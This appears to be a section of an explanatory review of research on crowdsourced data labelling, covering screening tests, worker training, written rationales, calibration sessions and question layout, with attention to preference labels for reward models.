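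Filters became less reliable over time. Huang and colleagues cite a 2014 recommendation to require workers to have a 95% approval rating and 500 approved tasks, but *Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* (Hauser, Moss and colleagues, 2023) cites observations that a 95% rating no longer protected researchers from bad data. Workers told Huang and colleagues that Amazon had stopped granting the Masters qualification in 2019, so requesters who required it excluded everyone who had joined since. They also said that when a task had a minimum response time, they often just did something else until the time was up.

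### Testing people on the job itself

A qualification test measures skill more directly. Huynh and colleagues explain that workers label a few items from the actual job, and only those whose answers match the experts' may continue. Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) used such a test in *A Needle in a Haystack* to find Mechanical Turk workers who could judge computer-written summaries. Judging summaries is closer to preference labelling than most tasks in earlier experiments, because the worker has to read and compare two texts.

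Only American workers with more than 1,000 approved tasks and a rating of at least 99% could take part. Two hundred of them studied definitions and examples, summarised the instructions in their own words, and judged three summaries. For each summary, they answered six yes-or-no questions, such as whether it was grammatical and whether it contained the article's most important information. One of the articles came with an attention check.

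| Stage | Workers remaining |
|---|---|
| Met the approval filter and took the test | 200 |
| Passed the attention check | 138 |
| Made at most one mistake | 26 |
| Finished an hour of further rating | 12 |
| Finished the final task within a week | 8 |

Nearly a third of these highly rated workers failed the attention check, so a 99% approval rating did not guarantee that a worker would read the instructions. The hour of rating tested only whether workers finished, and one of the 12 who finished had submitted most of the ratings in less time than it takes to read the articles.

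In the final task, workers compared summaries with a reference summary and scored how much of the information in each also appeared in the other. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to Cohen's kappa that can handle more than two workers. Alpha was 0.53 among the eight remaining workers and 0.08 among 276 others who had not taken the test.

The researchers tried to improve the unscreened data by discarding bad work afterwards. Dropping people who worked too fast or completed fewer than three tasks barely changed agreement. A statistical filter that estimates each worker's reliability raised alpha to 0.38. Its strictest setting raised alpha to 0.75 but left labels for only 18 of the 30 tasks. Testing workers first was cheaper than paying for hundreds of unusable answers.

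### Agreement without correctness

The screened workers agreed with each other, but there is no good evidence that they were right. On a sample of 50 questions, their scores had a correlation of 0.03 with experts' scores, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.61 to 0.65, so the true correlation could have been anything from strongly negative to fairly strongly positive. Workers from CloudResearch, a service that vets Mechanical Turk workers for researchers, had a similar correlation of 0.08. The language model GPT-4 reached 0.83 on the same questions, which suggests that the experts' scores weren't just noise.

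Testing people against an answer key selects a group that agrees. Everyone who passed had given almost the same 18 answers as the researchers, and so almost the same answers as each other. The test can't show whether they share good judgment or only the researchers' habits. Zhang and colleagues also report that their workers agreed better than three language researchers who did the same hour of rating, based on the best-matched pair in each group (a kappa of 0.55 for the workers and 0.27 for the researchers). But 12 workers form 66 pairs and three researchers form only three, so the workers' highest kappa would usually be larger even if the two groups agreed equally well overall.

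### What a test costs workers and the data

Either the researchers or the workers bear the cost of the time people spend on screening tests they fail. Zhang and colleagues spent $514 to find their 12 workers, or about $43 each. The test paid a dollar for roughly half an hour, so the 174 people who didn't pass earned about $2 an hour. Paying all 200 test-takers $15 an hour would have added $1,300 to the cost of the test, before Amazon's fees.

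Some requesters pay nothing for the screening test, and Kummerfeld objects because the people who fail have then worked for free. Kummerfeld favours a short paid job open to almost anyone, followed by invitations to those who did it well. The requester can use the labels from the first job, and workers don't need months of low-paid experience to qualify.

Like a high pass mark for a bonus, a strict test rejects many good workers. Someone who agrees with the answer key 90% of the time has only a 45% chance of making at most one mistake in 18 answers, if errors are independent. Losing half the good candidates may not matter for a small job, but it matters more to a requester who needs a hundred Korean speakers.

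When screening workers for preference comparisons, it is a serious mistake to test them on questions of taste. Suppose a test has ten pairs and a pass mark of eight, and three of the pairs offer a brief answer and a thorough one. If the answer key marks the thorough answer as correct each time, a worker who always prefers the brief one can score at most seven and will fail, however careful they are. Kummerfeld suggests that a requester with enough responses could give more weight to people from under-represented groups, but this can't help if the test has excluded a group completely.

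### Worked examples, practice and feedback

*Toward a Learning Science for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks* (Doroudi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) compared ways of teaching a difficult skill. The researchers gave Mechanical Turk workers questions that took several web searches to answer and asked them to write down their steps. They assigned workers to five groups in rotation as the workers accepted the job. Four groups had two training items before the five test questions.

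| Training | Answered at least one test question | Accuracy | Minutes per question | Training cost per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 48% | 8.3 | $0 |
| Solve two extra questions | 25% | 54% | 6.7 | $2.43 |
| Solve two, then see expert solutions | 26% | 51% | 6.7 | $2.44 |
| Read two expert solutions | 52% | 61% | 9.6 | $0.20 |
| Check two other workers' solutions | 44% | 55% | 9.5 | $1.00 |

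Reading expert solutions worked best, raising accuracy by 13 percentage points over no training, and cost 20 cents. About the same share of workers in both groups stayed to answer a test question, so differences in drop-out probably don't explain the gain. Practice caused about half of the workers who would otherwise have stayed to quit. Those who remained were presumably more persistent than average, but did only slightly better than untrained workers.

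Surprisingly, workers who solved practice questions and then read expert solutions did worse than workers who only read the solutions. The first group may have been tired after solving two questions, and they spent less time on each test question. They also had no reason to study the solutions, because the requester didn't pay them to and they could skip ahead. Workers who only read solutions earned ten cents for each and had to wait 30 seconds before moving on.

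The examples may have increased effort as well as understanding. Workers who had read them spent more time on each question and wrote longer accounts of their steps than untrained workers did. A newcomer who reads about an expert's long, careful search learns how much work the requester expects as well as how to do it.

An expert has to write the examples, so Doroudi and colleagues ran a second experiment in which workers checked their peers' solutions instead. When the researchers showed them only solutions above a certain length, workers learned even more than they did from expert examples. Length was apparently a good enough sign of quality for this task, where a long solution usually recorded more of the search, but it would be a poor filter for chatbot answers.

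Workers can also learn from feedback on their own attempts. Doroudi and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment by Dow and colleagues in which people wrote reviews of six products they owned. One group judged their own reviews, a second received comments from an expert, and a third got no feedback. Both kinds of feedback led to better reviews, and people with expert comments also revised their work more. Self-assessment is far cheaper because it needs no expert, but it depends on people seeing their own faults. *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues, 2021) cites later research in which poor workers overestimated their ability.

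Practice items can also bias workers. In 2010, Le and colleagues trained Mechanical Turk workers to judge the relevance of search results and varied how often each answer was correct in the training questions. Labels were most accurate when the training answers were spread evenly across the categories. If four out of five practice results are relevant, a worker learns that "relevant" is the safer guess when unsure. An even mix can also bias workers when one answer is very rare in the actual task. A worker who has trained on equal numbers of abusive and harmless comments may label too many as abusive in a batch where only one in fifty is, so the requester should probably tell workers that the mix will change.

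### Teaching people to write hard questions

Nangia and colleagues ran a randomised comparison of four ways to manage Mechanical Turk workers. Workers had to read a passage and write two multiple-choice questions about it that people could answer but language models of the time would find hard. All workers had an approval rating of at least 98% and at least 1,000 approved tasks, and the researchers aimed to pay at least $15 an hour.

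The baseline group received written instructions with good and bad examples. A second group also had to write one to three sentences explaining the reasoning behind each question and what made it difficult. The other two groups took a tutorial, in which they compared pairs of questions and then wrote some for experts to grade. The best 60% continued to three small rounds of writing. Workers received feedback after each round, and the best 80% continued and earned a bonus.

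In one of these two groups, three experts did all the grading. In the other, experts graded the tutorial and the first round, then promoted the best fifth of the workers to grade the rest. Of 150 people who completed the tutorial, 20% reached the final round.

The researchers collected about 1,500 questions from each group, had ten other workers answer a sample of 500, and compared people's accuracy with that of two language models, RoBERTa and UnifiedQA. The table gives the gap between people and model on questions where the people were unanimous.

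| Group | Gap with RoBERTa | Gap with UnifiedQA | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.0 points | 2.9 points | $1.75 |
| Written explanations | 5.5 points | 2.9 points | $2.00 |
| Feedback from workers | 9.7 points | 1.4 points | $5.00 |
| Feedback from experts | 13.9 points | 6.7 points | $3.76 |

Expert feedback roughly doubled the gap. Feedback from other workers widened it much less, although the procedure was otherwise nearly the same and cost more. The workers promoted to graders were inconsistent, with an alpha of 0.33 compared with 0.65 for the experts. Questions in their group also became harder mainly between the first and second rounds, the only time experts did the grading.

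Asking workers for explanations didn't make the questions harder. Nearly half of a sample of 100 explanations were copies or near-copies of others, and almost all of those were trivial, such as remarks that answering the question requires good knowledge. The rest were generally much better. Nangia and colleagues therefore leave open whether explanations would help if a requester first removed the workers who wrote trivial ones.

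The benefit of expert feedback partly depends on leaving out disputed questions. Across the whole sample, the gap between human and UnifiedQA accuracy was 3.0 points after expert feedback and 3.3 in the baseline group. Workers who received expert feedback wrote questions that were also harder for people, who agreed unanimously on only 58% of them, compared with 71% in the baseline group. Some of those questions required close reading, while others were probably ambiguous. Models trained on the harder questions did no better than models trained on the other sets.

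The experiment can't separate training from screening, because the successful group received feedback and also lost most of its members. A fifth group could have received the same feedback with no one dropped. The researchers could also have compared the finalists' answers to their first and last questions, since improvement by the same people can't come from selection.

Expert management is expensive at first, but the cost per question falls as the trained workers write more. Grading each worker took about half an hour of expert time per round, and the finalists earned about $120 during six or seven hours of training. After that, their questions cost $1.75 each, the same as the baseline. Training added about $2 per question for 1,580 questions, but would add only 20 cents per question if the same people wrote ten times as many.

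### Where brief training failed

For some tasks, there is little that training can teach workers. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked Mechanical Turk workers whether stories, news articles and recipes were written by a person or a machine. Untrained workers were right 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2, a language model from 2019. When it was GPT-3, its 2020 successor, they were right 49.9% of the time, which is no better than chance.

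The researchers then tried three kinds of training on 1,170 new workers, using text generated by GPT-3. One group read advice to look for repetition and false statements, and to ignore grammar and style. Another did three practice items and saw the right answer and an explanation after each. A third did the same with pairs of texts, one by a person and one by the model.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
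| None | 50% |
| Written advice | 52% |
| Practice with examples | 55% |
| Practice with pairs | 53% |

Only practice with examples produced a statistically reliable gain in accuracy overall, and even that gain wasn't reliable within any one kind of text. The training also changed what workers paid attention to. In samples of their comments, the share of reasons that concerned content rose from 25% to 50%, while the share about form, such as spelling and style, fell. Workers also became more confident, choosing "definitely" in about 65% of answers instead of 50%, a much larger rise than the one in their accuracy.

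The workers seem to have learned what they were taught, but it didn't help much because the texts contained few signs that a person could reliably use. Training works when there is a method or rule to teach, as with web searches, or with the detailed rules that helped Laux and colleagues' workers judge wheelchair access. If training brings no improvement on a task like telling recipes written by GPT-3 from those written by a cook, the requester shouldn't assume that the workers need a longer course.

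A task may also have no single right answer to teach. For *What's Mine becomes Yours*, Wegmann, van den Broek and Nguyen (2024) used pilot studies to develop a 15-minute interactive course on recognising when an interviewer paraphrases a guest. Agreement among trained workers was still low (alpha between 0.19 and 0.32). In one interview, the guest said that maybe the money would help and the host replied that it couldn't hurt. Nine of 20 workers called the reply a paraphrase. Both readings are reasonable, and the researchers kept the disagreement in their data instead of treating it as error. They had no untrained group, so their study doesn't show how much the course helped.

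### Calibration sessions

In a calibration session, several workers label the same items and then agree on how to apply the instructions. A trainer might choose 20 pairs of chatbot answers, write down a reference judgment for each, and have everyone label them alone. The group then discusses the pairs where workers disagreed with each other or with the reference. If half the workers preferred a polite answer with a factual error and half preferred a blunt but accurate one, the trainer may decide that accuracy comes first, add this to the guidelines, and test the group on 20 new pairs. They repeat this until agreement is high enough.

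The evidence for these sessions is mostly indirect. They combine worked examples, which helped workers in Doroudi and colleagues' study, with expert feedback, which helped people write reviews and probably helped the question writers in Nangia and colleagues' study. But people in those experiments learned one at a time, and none of the experiments tested whether discussing disagreements as a group adds anything.

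Calibration can also raise agreement without improving anyone's judgment. If 60% of people would prefer answer A to answer B because A is shorter, two attentive workers will agree 52% of the time. If the trainer then announces a preference for short answers and 95% of workers choose A, agreement rises to about 90%. A reward model trained on those labels will put A ahead by 2.9 points on the Bradley-Terry scale instead of 0.4, overstating a slight public preference as a near-certainty.

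Whether training should override workers' own preferences depends on what the requester wants to measure. A company may have good reasons to put accuracy before politeness, and then workers who apply its rule consistently are giving it the right labels. If the company wants to know what users like, the trainer's opinion biases the data. The same training session can correct a misreading of the instructions on one pair of responses and override an honest difference of taste on the next.

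A requester can guard against this by saving the labels people gave before the discussion, which show how divided they were. To find out whether judgment has improved, the requester also needs new items and a standard that the trainer didn't set. For factual errors, someone who took no part in the session could check the labels against the facts. For matters of taste, the standard could be the choices of ordinary users. Clark and colleagues knew who or what had written each text, so they could check workers' accuracy, and they found that higher agreement among workers did not go with higher accuracy.

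## Asking workers to explain their judgments

Requesters can ask workers for a rationale, a written or highlighted reason for each label. In the best-known experiment, this made individual workers 15 percentage points more accurate and hardly slowed down the experienced ones. But those workers could copy their reasons from the page in front of them, which workers can't do when they judge which of two chatbot answers has the better tone.

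### Four ways a reason might help

| Possible benefit | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Careless work costs more, because inventing a reason takes about as long as doing the job | Fewer random answers, even if nobody reads the reasons, and little change among careful workers |
| The worker thinks again | Careful workers improve too |
| Another person can check the label | Checkers who see the label and the reason catch more mistakes than checkers who see only the label |
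| A model has more to learn from | A model trained on labels and reasons does better than one trained on the same labels alone |

Researchers first collected rationales to help models learn. *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to a 2007 study by Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, in which people highlighted the words that made a film review positive or negative. Highlighting doubled the time per review. The labellers were one of the researchers and two students, and the team already trusted them, so the study didn't test whether giving reasons made the labels more accurate.

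### Copying evidence from a web page

*Why Is That Relevant?* (McDonnell, Lease and colleagues, 2016) tested the effect of asking Mechanical Turk workers to support their judgments. Workers read a search query and a web page, then rated the page's relevance on a four-point scale. In one version of the task they gave only the rating, and in the other they also had to copy two or three sentences from the page to support it. Both versions paid five cents and were open to anyone. Five workers judged each of 700 pages in each version. The researchers simplified the ratings to "relevant" or "not relevant" and compared them with official judgments from a US government research programme.

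In another version, a reviewer saw the first worker's rating and excerpt, then confirmed or changed the rating. The table combines the 2016 results for single workers with the majority-vote results that Kutlu and colleagues later reported from the same data.

| Version | Fewest workers | Five workers |
|---|---|---|
| Rating only | 65% (one worker) | 84% |
| Rating and excerpt | 80% (one worker) | 92% |
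| Rating and excerpt, then review | 85% (one worker, one reviewer) | 96% (one worker, four reviewers) |

Nobody used the excerpts to correct the ratings, so the gain in accuracy must have come from how people worked or from which workers stayed. Kutlu and colleagues compared the experience of workers who were asked for excerpts with that of workers who weren't, using the 43% of the data that remained after the rest was later lost. Workers who had rated at least 20 pages made up a similar share of both groups. Among these experienced workers, accuracy was about 15 points higher when excerpts were required, compared with 13 points higher among the others.

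That pattern suggests that excerpts do more than deter newcomers from clicking at random. But experienced workers were only 63% accurate without excerpts, so many of them may have been careless too. Kutlu and colleagues also acknowledge that some workers may have avoided or abandoned the excerpt version because it paid the same five cents but looked slower. If careless workers did so most often, part of the gain is a selection effect.

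The published figures are also hard to reconcile. Without excerpts, workers' agreement was 0.61 on Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people, which implies that any two workers agreed at least 80% of the time. Since workers were right only 65% of the time, when one was wrong, another must usually have been wrong too, and a vote can't correct mistakes that most voters share. On these numbers, a simple majority of five could be right on at most 78% of pages, but the reported figure is 84%. With excerpts, the limit is 87% and the reported figure is 92%. The researchers took the vote on the four-point scale before simplifying it, which may explain some of the discrepancy. Excerpts improved every measure they reported, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

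Experienced workers averaged 29 seconds a page when they had to copy an excerpt supporting their judgment, and 27 when they didn't. McDonnell and colleagues suggest that people who judge a page properly have already found the supporting passage, so copying it adds little time. Newcomers took longer to reach full speed when they had to give excerpts, so a requester who pays five cents a page for both versions pays them less per hour for the one with excerpts. Only 8% of workers judged 20 or more pages, though they supplied about half the judgments.

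### What the reviewers added

By the researchers' count, reviewers corrected 82% of the first workers' mistakes and introduced no new ones. The first workers were right on 78% of pages, so using the reviewers' answers would bring accuracy to 96%, the same as with four reviewers. The researchers' figure for a single reviewer is lower, at 85%, partly because they treated the two ratings as equal votes and counted every tie as "not relevant".

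One worker rated a page "definitely not relevant" to a search for dogs to adopt, but copied a passage from it about rescue dogs that needed homes. The reviewer realised the rating was probably a slip and changed it. Without the excerpt, the reviewer would have had to read the page to find the mistake.

The experiment doesn't show how often reviewers needed that help, because no group of reviewers saw only the rating. Reviewers also had to write why they agreed or disagreed, so some of their accuracy may have come from explaining their own judgment.

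Kutlu and colleagues also tried using the excerpts without a reviewer. A program compared the five excerpts for each page and discarded ratings whose excerpts shared little text with the others. This raised the accuracy of the five-worker vote from 92% to 96%. But they report that the same kind of filter lowered accuracy in their larger earlier study, *Crowd vs. Expert* (2018), which collected about 25,000 judgments. A requester should therefore test such a filter on items with known answers before relying on it.

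### Showing workers a counter-argument

A reason can also change another worker's mind. In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) asked Mechanical Turk workers whether a sentence showed that a particular person had lived in a particular place. The rules were tricky. Workers were to assume that national officials had lived in the country they served, so a sentence that called someone the president of Botswana counted, but working in a place didn't count by itself.

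In one group, 51 workers only answered the questions, and 59% of their answers were right. Another 116 workers answered, justified each answer in writing, read an argument for the opposite answer and then decided whether to switch. In this group, 66% of first answers and 71% of final answers were right.

Workers in the second group gave their first answers before writing anything about the sentence, so the seven-point gain in those answers may have come from knowing they would have to defend their answers, or from what they had learned on earlier sentences. Higher pay may also have contributed. Each step paid five cents, so these workers earned three times as much per sentence, and they could earn bonuses for good arguments and correct final answers. Drapeau and colleagues also can't rule out a selection effect, although similar shares of both groups dropped out.

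Workers were persuaded by bad arguments as well as good ones. In an early version, almost as many workers abandoned a right answer as corrected a wrong one. In another test, workers changed their answers 46% of the time after reading arguments by the researchers, compared with 20% after reading arguments by other workers, but the share of changes that led to the right answer did not differ reliably.

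Drapeau and colleagues therefore looked for workers who could judge an argument. They picked those whose own justifications scored as more complex on a readability formula, and these workers reached 78% after seeing counter-arguments. However, the formula may be unreliable. Three of the four researchers behind MicroTalk later tried it in pilot tests of a similar system and found that it had little effect and excluded many workers.

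That later system, *Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018), trained workers to recognise a good argument, then paired those who disagreed to argue in a live chat. On 23 sentences of the same kind, discussion improved workers' accuracy by 16.7 points over their first answers, compared with 6.8 points for a single written counter-argument. On a word puzzle with up to ten possible answers, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8% with discussion. Only 12 people did the puzzle, and none reconsidered their answers without a discussion, so some of the gain might have come from having another try.

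Workers who had discussed their answers then scored 73.9% on new sentences, compared with 66.7% for workers who had seen no arguments. This difference could easily be chance, so it doesn't clearly show that arguing taught workers to do better alone.

### Would more plain labels do as well?

One justified and reconsidered answer cost as much as three plain ones. Drapeau and colleagues compared the two approaches by simulating different budgets with answers they had already collected. At 40 cents a sentence, enough for eight plain labels, accuracy was 64% with plain labels and 77% with their full system and selected workers. At $1.20, their system reached 84%, while plain labels had stopped improving at about 65%.

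More labels didn't help because most workers made the same mistake on many of the sentences. If each worker has a 40% chance of being right, a majority vote of five workers will be right 32% of the time, and a vote of 25 only 15%. When workers can argue for their answers, a minority who have understood the rule can persuade the others.

Drapeau and colleagues chose 20 sentences that earlier workers had found especially hard, and the right answer to every one was "yes", so someone who always said yes would have scored 100%. "Yes" may also have been easier to argue, since a worker could point to a phrase and a rule, whereas arguing "no" meant showing that nothing in the sentence was enough. The experiment therefore can't separate better reasoning from a general shift towards "yes". A fair test would include equally hard sentences whose answer was "no". The simulated budget also left out the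 cost of training workers and finding the ones who argued well.

Most items are easier than these. When workers are usually right and their errors are independent, a majority vote already corrects many mistakes, leaving fewer that an argument could correct.

Live discussion is also expensive. Each participant in Cicero earned 50 cents per discussion, so discussing one disagreement cost a dollar, the price of 20 plain labels. A discussion took each worker almost four minutes on average, compared with 14 seconds to reconsider an answer after reading one argument. Chen and colleagues say that a requester who needs training data may do better to buy more labels and accept some errors. They recommend argument for difficult test sets and high-stakes decisions.

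Asking workers to copy excerpts that explain their judgments seems to be better value than using more workers. McDonnell and colleagues got close to 90% accuracy from three workers who gave excerpts, at 15 cents a page, and at most 86% from five who didn't, at 25 cents a page. In their pilot, the researchers paid ten cents for each rating with an excerpt. At that rate, three workers would cost 30 cents a page and the advantage would be small.

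### When reasons are empty or misleading

Asking for explanations doesn't always improve the work. In the comparison by Nangia and colleagues, written explanations alone did not lead workers to write harder test questions. But that experiment measured question difficulty rather than label accuracy, so it doesn't contradict the results on web pages.

Workers can also write explanations that don't support their answers. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022) found an extreme example in a set of crowdsourced explanations for answers to common-sense questions. The sentence "Rivers flow trough [sic] valleys" was the explanation for 119 of 1,221 questions but seemed to fit only one. A program can check that a copied excerpt comes from the page, but a free-form explanation is harder to check.

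A worker may give a sensible reason for a label that isn't why they chose it. According to *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023), researchers who build datasets of rationales typically give people the correct label and ask them to justify it. Workers can evidently justify labels they didn't choose, so they can also justify a guess.

Having to give a reason may also push workers towards the answer that is easiest to defend. In the web-page task, workers could justify "relevant" with one good passage, but no passage could prove that the rest of a page was irrelevant. Some workers who chose "not relevant" wrote "N/A" in the box. Kutlu and colleagues considered asking for excerpts only from people who chose "relevant", but feared that workers would then choose "not relevant" to save effort. They kept the requirement for both answers, which may have created a smaller bias towards "relevant".

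### Written reasons in preference data

Workers can find it much harder to justify a preference between two chatbot answers than a judgment about a page's relevance. They can point to a factual error or a missing step, but may struggle to say why one reply sounds more natural. Suppose 60% of workers prefer answer A for its tone, while answer B contains more detail. If a quarter of the workers who prefer A choose B instead because detail is easier to explain, A's share falls to 45%, and a reward model trained on these labels learns to rank B above A.

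NVIDIA has asked workers to explain their preferences between answers since at least 2024. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), workers from the vendor Scale AI scored two answers separately for qualities such as correctness, then chose the better one and explained their choice. Three to five people judged most pairs.

The researchers used the preference scores, not the reasons, to decide which data to keep. Agreement among the original judgments was only moderate (kappa 0.49). Discarding outlying judgments and the 10% of pairs on which people still disagreed widely raised kappa to 0.84, and removing pairs with no overall preference raised it to 0.88. The researchers would therefore have discarded a sound judgment whose score was out of line, even if the worker's reason could have shown a reviewer that the majority had missed an error.

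The researchers used the workers' reasons to train one model to write a similar justification and then name the better answer. They trained another model only to name the better answer, and tested both on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with an agreed winner.

| Trained to produce | Overall | Hard chat questions | Maths and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justification and verdict | 88.1% | 82.2% | 84.9% |
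| Verdict only | 90.0% | 80.0% | 90.9% |

Training the model on workers' reasons made it worse overall, mainly on maths and code. A sentence or two about why an answer is better may not teach a model how to find a bug, and the model had to imitate the workers' wording as well as their choices. The small gain on hard chat questions suggests that reasons could be more useful where the differences between answers are harder to define, but a gap of two points between two models is weak evidence. An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, which gives a score without an explanation, reached 91.5%, and the best model trained on scores reached 94.1%.

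This comparison tests whether reasons help a model learn, not whether writing them improved the workers' choices. Every worker had to give a reason, so there was no comparison group. The larger HelpSteer3 dataset has the same limitation. Wang and colleagues asked for 10 to 50 words per choice and again filtered by score. They also banned the use of language models, but the ban is difficult to enforce, and a worker who has a chatbot write the reason no longer needs to read either answer.

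Letting workers see each other's reasons would be riskier for preferences than for facts. Schaekermann and colleagues (2018) observe that earlier studies of argument between workers, including MicroTalk, assumed that every disagreement could be resolved. But two people who want different things from a chatbot may both be right, and if one persuades the other, the requester loses one of their preferences. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) reports that arguments written by language models also changed how plausible people on Prolific found the possible answers to common-sense questions. A requester who shows workers an AI-written critique before they choose may partly be measuring how persuasive the critique is.

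A requester could test whether asking for reasons improves preference labels by having a random half of the workers explain their choices and paying that half for the extra time. Both halves should judge some pairs with a factual error in one answer and some that differ only in style. If giving reasons makes workers more careful, those who explain their choices should catch more of the errors. If their choices on the style pairs also move away from those of ordinary users, the requirement is changing the preferences that the labels are meant to record.

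## Question wording, layout and response scales

Besides choosing whether to ask workers for a reason, a requester decides how to word the question, how many questions to put on a screen and which answers to offer. Similar workers on the same pay give different labels when these details change. Some changes remove mistakes, while others bias workers towards a particular answer.

### Rating Wikipedia articles

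*Crowdsourcing User Studies With Mechanical Turk* (Kittur, Chi and Suh, 2008) compared ratings of Wikipedia articles by workers paid five cents per article with those of experienced Wikipedia administrators. In the first version, 58 workers scored 14 articles on qualities such as accuracy and neutrality, and wrote what each article needed. Nearly half the comments were useless, and eight people gave 73% of the suspect responses.

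The researchers then changed the form so that, before rating an article, new workers had to count its references, images and sections and give four to six keywords that summarised it.

| Result | First form | Form with factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Useless comments or summaries | 48.6% | 2.5% |
| Finished in under a minute | 30.5% | 6.5% |
| Median time | 1 min 30 s | 4 min 6 s |
| Correlation with administrators' ratings | 0.50 | 0.66 |

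Better pay can't explain the improvement, because at the median speed workers earned $2.00 an hour on the first form and 73 cents on the second. But the lower hourly pay may have driven away people who wanted quick money, since the share of workers who rated eight or more articles fell from 16% to 5%.

Kittur and colleagues ran the two versions one after the other instead of assigning workers at random, and they changed several things at once. With only 14 articles, the rise in the correlation could easily be chance. The fall in useless text is too large to be chance, but the figures for the two versions don't measure quite the same thing. On the first form, "None" counted as a useless answer to what an article needed, even if the worker thought it needed nothing.

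Kittur and colleagues concluded from the experiment that honest work should take no more effort than cheating that would go unnoticed. Suppose an honest rating takes three minutes on the first form, while a random score and a vague comment take ten seconds, so cheating saves almost three minutes. On the second form, a cheat who wants to be paid has to open the article, count the references and find keywords. After that, the cheat knows the article well enough to rate it honestly in a few more seconds. In the model by Ho and colleagues, the second form reduces the extra effort careful work takes, whereas a bonus increases the reward for it.

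Workers can also tell from the factual questions that someone may check their answers. These questions probably offer less protection now, because a chatbot can count references and suggest keywords in seconds.

Requesters have also added reading checks to preference comparisons. For *LLMAdBench* (2026), 12 students and researchers compared chatbot replies that contained advertisements. As a check, they had to say which reply placed the advertisement earlier and submit its text. Someone who passes has found the advertisement but may not have read the rest of either reply.

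### One screen or two

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, varied only the arrangement of the questions. In November and December 2022, they randomly assigned each of 917 American workers on Prolific to one of five versions of a form for labelling tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. All the workers read the same definitions and examples and earned a fixed hourly wage. Three workers labelled each of the same 3,000 tweets in every version.

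| Form | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Workers applied both labels least often on the single screen. Perhaps they ticked one box and moved on, whereas separate screens made them consider each question. Workers who went through all their tweets twice applied each label less often when it came in the second round. Kern and colleagues suggest they may have been tired by then.

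The researchers next trained a separate BERT model, a language model from 2018, on the labels from each form. They tested each model on labels from all five forms, using balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to tweets with and without the label. For offensive language, the model trained on single-screen labels scored 77.2%, and the others scored between 79.2% and 80.2%. The models also classified some tweets differently. But each model was no better at predicting labels from its own form than labels from the others, so the models don't seem to have learned five distinct concepts of hate speech.

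Kern and colleagues had no answer key and did not treat the tweets' original labels as correct. If each tweet has one right label, some of the forms caused more errors than others. But if reasonable people can apply the definitions differently, the form partly determined what counted as hate speech in the data. The experiment can't show which is true, so the researchers want dataset builders to publish the forms they used.

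### Fifty-two questions about one video

Asking several questions at once saves time when the material is slow to read or watch. In *Much Ado About Time*, Sigurdsson, Russakovsky and colleagues (2016) asked Mechanical Turk workers which household activities appeared in video clips of about 30 seconds, played at double speed. The 52 main questions included whether someone was interacting with a laptop. Some workers answered one question per viewing, while others saw all 52 and ticked those that applied.

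| Form | Activities found (recall) | Ticks that were right (precision) | Minutes to cover all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question per viewing | 56.3% | 81.0% | 8.61 |
| All 52 questions | 45.0% | 86.4% | 1.10 |

Workers who saw all the questions missed more activities, but the requester could afford seven of them for the price of one full pass with single questions. If each worker finds a share r of the activities and misses them independently, n workers together find

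1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

With r at 0.45, five workers should find 95% of the activities. In a later test by Sigurdsson and colleagues, five combined passes found only 85.3%, probably because workers tended to miss the same activities. Single questions took slightly more time and found 66.7%. Precision was slightly lower with the combined passes (81.2%) than with single questions (83.0%), because an activity counted if even one worker ticked it.

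Workers also answered the single-question form less carefully than might be expected, spending about ten seconds on each viewing although the average clip took 15 seconds to play. Most of their answers were "no". They told the researchers that this worried them, and they may have ticked doubtful activities to compensate. In a form with three questions per viewing, adding questions whose answer was known to be "yes" improved both recall and precision.

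Sigurdsson and colleagues tried two ways to make workers more careful with the long list, and both failed. When workers had to answer yes or no to each question, instead of ticking only the activities that appeared, recall fell from 63.3% to 55.7% and precision from 88.8% to 84.6%. Asking for a 20-word description of the clip added 36 seconds without clearly improving accuracy. Factual questions worked for Kittur and colleagues, but on a task where many people were cheating, whereas Sigurdsson and colleagues had already restricted the job to workers with a 98% approval rating and blocked the worst of them.

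The number of questions made little difference on clips shorter than 20 seconds. Two long chatbot answers are more like the longer clips, so asking several questions after one reading should save money. But the hate speech experiment shows that putting questions together can change the answers.

### Rating answers or comparing them

A requester can ask workers to score each answer separately or to choose between two. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both kinds of judgment on answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot model. People scored individual answers from one to seven, and in comparisons they chose either answer or "equal". The researchers then checked whether the higher-rated answer in each of 500 pairs had also won the comparison.

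| Ratings and comparisons | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Gave the same result | 40.6% |
| One gave a tie and the other a winner | 45.0% |
| Gave opposite winners | 14.2% |

Bansal and colleagues found that the two methods gave different results for about 60% of pairs. In most of these cases, one method produced a tie and the other didn't. When both produced a winner, it was the same answer about two-thirds of the time. Ratings produced more ties, probably because about 80% of answers scored above four, which left few grades to separate them.

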